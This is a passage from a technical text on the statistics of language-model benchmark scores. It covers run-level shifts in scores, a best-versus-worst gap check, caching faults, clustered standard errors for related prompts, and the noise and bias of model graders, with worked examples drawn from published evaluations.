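and this method removes only the first term. By the end of a chain, the model has usually settled on an answer, so q is close to 0 or 1 and the first term is small. Suppose that half the chains for a prompt end with q = 0.98 and half with q = 0.02. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.23, a reduction of 8%, and removing the rest would take repeated generations.

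## Checking that prompts and generations are independent

The formulas for the error of a score assume that answers are independent and, for the population target, that prompts are too. Answers are dependent if a server fault spoils many of them at once, and prompts are dependent if several are about the same passage. Grading by a language model adds randomness and can add a bias that repetition doesn't remove.

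### When a whole run moves together

Suppose an evaluator runs the 500-prompt example five times but sets the reply limit too low in one run. That run cuts off long answers and scores 50% instead of about 60%. The five-run average falls to about 58%, more than three fixed-benchmark standard errors below the true 60%.

The usual error bars would hardly change. If τ² is the variance of the shifts that affect whole runs, the variance of the average score becomes approximately

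w/(nk) + σ²/n + τ²/k.

The last term doesn't contain n, so adding prompts doesn't reduce it. The estimate s²(p̂)/n misses it because a shared shift moves all the prompt means together and leaves their spread unchanged. The estimate ŵ/(nk) includes only τ²/(nk), a tiny fraction of that term.

Such faults are easy to introduce. Zhou and colleagues found that 20 of their GPT-4.1 requests had used a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 4,096. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), some judge models returned empty replies because the token limit allowed for a score but not for the reasoning before it. A provider can also change its servers between runs. Fixing the random seed rarely helps, because most providers' interfaces either offer no seed control or do not keep outputs repeatable when the infrastructure changes (*ReasonBENCH*, 2025).

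Answers can also be correlated without any fault in the runs. Wang points out that the seed used to train a model can affect its answers to different questions together, so scores from separately trained copies may not vary as they would if the answers were independent. In Wang's comparisons of such copies, significant differences were more common than chance would predict on one benchmark and less common on another.

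### The run-spread check

If the answers to different prompts are independent, the standard deviation between run scores on the same prompts should be close to √(ŵ/n). An evaluator with the full table of marks can calculate and compare the two. The prompt-level estimate, √(ŵ/n), is much more precise, as shown earlier, but a shift shared across prompts within a run shows up only in the run scores.

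A reader without the individual marks can use the binomial standard error as an upper limit. As explained earlier, the standard deviation between runs on the same prompts cannot exceed

**√(μ(1−μ)/n),**

apart from chance in estimating it from a few runs. The two are equal only if every prompt has the same pass probability.

Some papers report only the best and worst runs' scores. The table shows the expected gap between these two scores if runs are independent and scores are roughly normal, in standard deviations of a single run's score. The last column shows how far the measured standard deviation can exceed the true one by chance.

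| Number of runs | Expected gap between best and worst | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Ratio of measured to true standard deviation that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 1.37 |
| 23 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.16 |

In the 500-prompt example, a run's score has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The highest and lowest scores from five runs should therefore differ by about 3.3 points on average, and a gap above 5.5 would be suspicious. The run that scored 50% would easily fail this check. With three runs, the check detects only large shifts.

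When the check fails, the evaluator should look in the unusual runs for empty replies, errors and answers that stop at the token limit. Dropping a run just because its score is low would bias the average. If the evaluator finds no cause, dividing the variance of the run scores by k gives a safer estimate for the fixed benchmark than ŵ/(nk), because it includes the shared shifts. This estimate still requires the runs to be independent of one another.

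### Unexplained gaps in published scores

Zhang and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst single-generation runs for each of their four models on each benchmark. They treat these gaps as evidence that one generation is unreliable, in line with their variance formula. They do not compare the gaps with the size the formula predicts, but their published figures are enough to make that comparison.

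Qwen 2.5 7B scored 53.0% on the 12,187 prompts of MMLU-Pro, with an estimated w of 0.095. One run's score should have a standard deviation of √(0.095/12,187), or 0.28 points, so the expected gap over 50 runs is 4.5 × 0.28 = 1.3 points, which matches the reported gap.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.1% on the same prompts. Even at the upper limit, the standard deviation would be 0.45 points and the expected gap 2.0. The reported gap is 10.0 points. The table gives the same calculation for all four models on the two benchmarks, assuming that each gap covers the 50 runs:

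| Benchmark and model | Predicted gap, in points | Expected gap at the upper limit | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, Ministral 8B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 8B | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
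| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The predictions for Qwen and Ministral are within 0.1 points of the reported gaps, but all four Llama gaps are too large for the answers to be independent. No gap on IFEval or MuSR is clearly above the limit, but these benchmarks are smaller, so a shift of a few points would be hard to detect.

A different way of counting runs wouldn't explain the largest gaps. Even a million independent runs would have an expected gap of less than 10 standard deviations. For Llama 8B, the reported gaps are at least 22 standard deviations on MMLU-Pro and 19 on GSM8K.

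Something other than independent sampling of answers must have moved whole runs, but the latest version of the paper gives no cause. Since Qwen's gaps on the same benchmarks are normal, the cause probably lies in how the Llama runs were set up or served, though the published figures are not enough to identify it. Publishing all 50 run scores would make it possible to distinguish one broken run from a gradual drift, which a gap cannot do because it depends on only two runs.

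The averages may still be sound. If one GSM8K run was 18 points too low, it would have lowered the 50-run average by only about 0.4 points. But treating the 18.6-point gap as the normal effect of sampling would overestimate that effect almost sixfold.

### Faults that the spread does not reveal

Caching makes repeated answers identical, so it reduces the spread. Anand sent repeated requests to judge models through a gateway that stored replies. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, and the estimated noise was zero. The run-spread check would not have detected this, because both ŵ and the variance between runs would have been close to zero. Anand found the caching by logging each response's identifier.

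If every repeated answer is a copy of the first, k runs contain no more information than one. Every prompt mean is then 0 or 1, so the population error bar s²(p̂)/n is correct for a single run, but the fixed-benchmark error bar is wrongly zero. Before concluding that a model is perfectly consistent, an evaluator should compare the full texts of repeated answers, not just their scores.

The check can also miss a server change if the runs are mixed together. Zhou and colleagues submitted all five requests for each problem in the same batch job, and the provider could process them in any order, so a change partway through the job could have affected all five runs equally. An evaluator who records the time and model version of every request can compare early answers with late ones.

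### Related prompts

Rerunning a model on the same prompts cannot show whether the prompts are related. Many benchmarks contain groups of related prompts. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each of its math problems in several languages. If a model misinterprets a passage, it may get every question about that passage wrong.

Miller handles this with a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that treats the groups as independent instead of the individual questions. Let s_i be the mark on prompt i, or the prompt mean if there are several generations, and let s̄ be the score. The squared clustered standard error is

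**SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),**

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts in the same group. If prompts in a group tend to be above or below average together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If their marks are uncorrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Suppose the prompts in the earlier six-prompt table form three groups: A and B, C and D, and E and F. The prompt means are 1 and 1 in the first group, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, and 0.25 and 0 in the third, and the score is 0.542. The sum of the products is 0.740, and dividing by 6² gives 0.0205. Adding this to the ordinary variance of 0.0267 gives 0.0473, so the standard error rises from 16.4 to 21.7 points. Three groups are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for a real benchmark.

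Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error, in points | Clustered standard error, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the effective sample size, which is about 1,030 for DROP's 9,622 questions and about 710 for MGSM's 2,500. MGSM has ten versions of each problem, so the ratio would be about √10 = 3.16 if a model always got all ten right or all ten wrong. The measured ratio is 1.88, so translations add some information, but much less than new problems would.

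Related prompts enlarge only the between-prompt part of the variance. The prompts in a group have similar pass probabilities, but the luck of each answer is still separate. If every group has m prompts and r is the correlation between the pass probabilities of two prompts in the same group, the variance of the score is

w/(nk) + (σ²/n) · [1 + (m−1)·r].

Suppose the 500 prompts in the running example came in groups of five with r = 0.5. The factor in brackets is 3, so the between-prompt part rises from 2.8 to 8.4 squared points. With one generation per prompt, the standard error for the population target rises from 2.19 to 3.22 points. The variance ceiling falls from 1.71 to 1.24, which makes extra generations less useful. The fixed-benchmark error stays at 1.41 points.

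A bootstrap should resample whole groups, keeping each group's prompts and generations together. For a paired comparison, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences between the two models' marks.

### Random grading

Grading noise normally enters the within-prompt variance. Let g be the chance that a grader passes a particular answer. The prompt's pass probability p is then the average of g over all the answers the model might give, and the variance of one mark is

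p(1−p) = E[g(1−g)] + Var(g).

The first term comes from the grader's randomness and the second from differences between answers. The first term is zero if the grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

Suppose a grader in the 500-prompt example gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, at random. The three pass probabilities become 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The within-prompt variance w rises from 0.10 to 0.129, of which 0.048 comes from the grader, and the between-prompt variance σ² falls from 0.14 to 0.113. The expected score also falls, from 60% to 59%. More generations would average out the extra noise, but the expected score would stay at 59%.

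Repeated runs alone cannot separate the grader's randomness from the model's. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent set-up 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks that require software tools. For each task, a language model writes a list of key points that a good solution should cover. Another model call then judges the agent's work against that list. Every run repeats both steps, so the same work could pass under one list and fail under another.

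The 23 runs averaged 69.4%, ranging from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This is above the upper limit under independence, which is √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points, but the excess is only suggestive. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 4.2 to 7.6 points, which includes the limit. If the true value were exactly at the limit, chance would produce an estimate of 5.4 or more about 15% of the time.

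But the true value would be at the limit only if all 95 tasks were equally hard for the agent, which is unlikely. With an ICC of just 0.2, the expected standard deviation falls to 4.2 points, and the chance of seeing 5.4 or more to about 3%.

A random grader could explain part of this. If it judges each task independently, it moves pass probabilities towards the middle and brings the spread closer to the limit. It cannot push the spread past the limit, because the marks are still independent and either 0 or 1. Exceeding the limit would require something shared across tasks, such as an update that made the judge model stricter in some runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their reruns mix variation in the agent's work with variation in the grading. They say that separating the two would require grading the same recorded work repeatedly, with both fixed and newly written lists of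 key points.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, did a regrading test of this kind on a benchmark of agents that use tools and images. They ran the judge three times on the same recorded attempts, then separately reran the whole evaluation three times. The table gives the standard deviation of the score in each case:

| Agent | Judge repeated on fixed attempts, in points | Whole evaluation repeated, in points |
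|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

For GPT-5.4, squaring the two figures suggests that the judge accounts for about 60% of the variance between runs. For Kimi, the judge alone appears to vary more than the whole evaluation. If the grading works the same way in both tests, this can only be chance. Three runs are too few to measure either share, but the results show that grading noise can matter as much as the agent's own randomness. All four figures are well below the upper limit of about 3.1 points for 258 tasks, so they show no sign of a shift between runs.

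An evaluator can get a better estimate of E[g(1−g)] from the same regrading by applying the formula for ŵ to each answer, with the repeated verdicts as the marks. If E[g(1−g)] is a large share of w, grading each answer several times and averaging the verdicts may cost less than generating new answers.

### Persistent bias in a judge

Averaging removes a judge's random errors, but not its tendency to be too strict or too lenient. Zhu and colleagues add this to the variance formula. If an evaluator picks K judges at random from a pool of K_pool and uses them for every answer, the extra variance is

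(σ_J²/K) · (K_pool − K)/(K_pool − 1),

where σ_J² is the variance of the judges' biases. Neither the number of prompts nor the number of generations appears in this term.

A pool of five judges scored Qwen 2.5 7B on the 80 conversations of MT-Bench, on a scale from 1 to 10. With one judge and one generation per conversation, the choice of judge contributes a variance of 0.947, and everything else contributes 0.041. Ten generations per conversation would leave the variance from the choice of judge unchanged and lower the rest to 0.021.

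Their remedy is to rotate the judges so that each grades the same number of answers, which costs no more than using a single judge if every judge has the same price. The judges' biases relative to the panel average then cancel, but an error that all five share remains in the score.

When the same judge grades two models, its general strictness largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, but a preference for one of the models does not. Ma and colleagues regraded the attempts of ten agents with different judges. Compared with a Gemini judge, a Qwen judge scored agents built on Qwen models 6.8 points higher on average, but other agents only 1.3 points higher. Anand calculates that, because of such preferences, a single judge scoring answers from 0 to 5 could not reliably detect differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, even with unlimited questions.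 These figures also depend on the pool of judges, which included a deliberately weak one.

Comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with human verdicts gives an estimate of its bias. In Ma and colleagues' test, three experts marked 100 recorded attempts and passed 44 by majority vote. The benchmark's default judge passed 34. It failed 12 attempts that the experts passed and passed 2 that they failed, so the paired standard error of the 10-point difference is about 3.6 points. The judge is therefore probably too strict, and marking more attempts by hand would give a more precise estimate of the bias.
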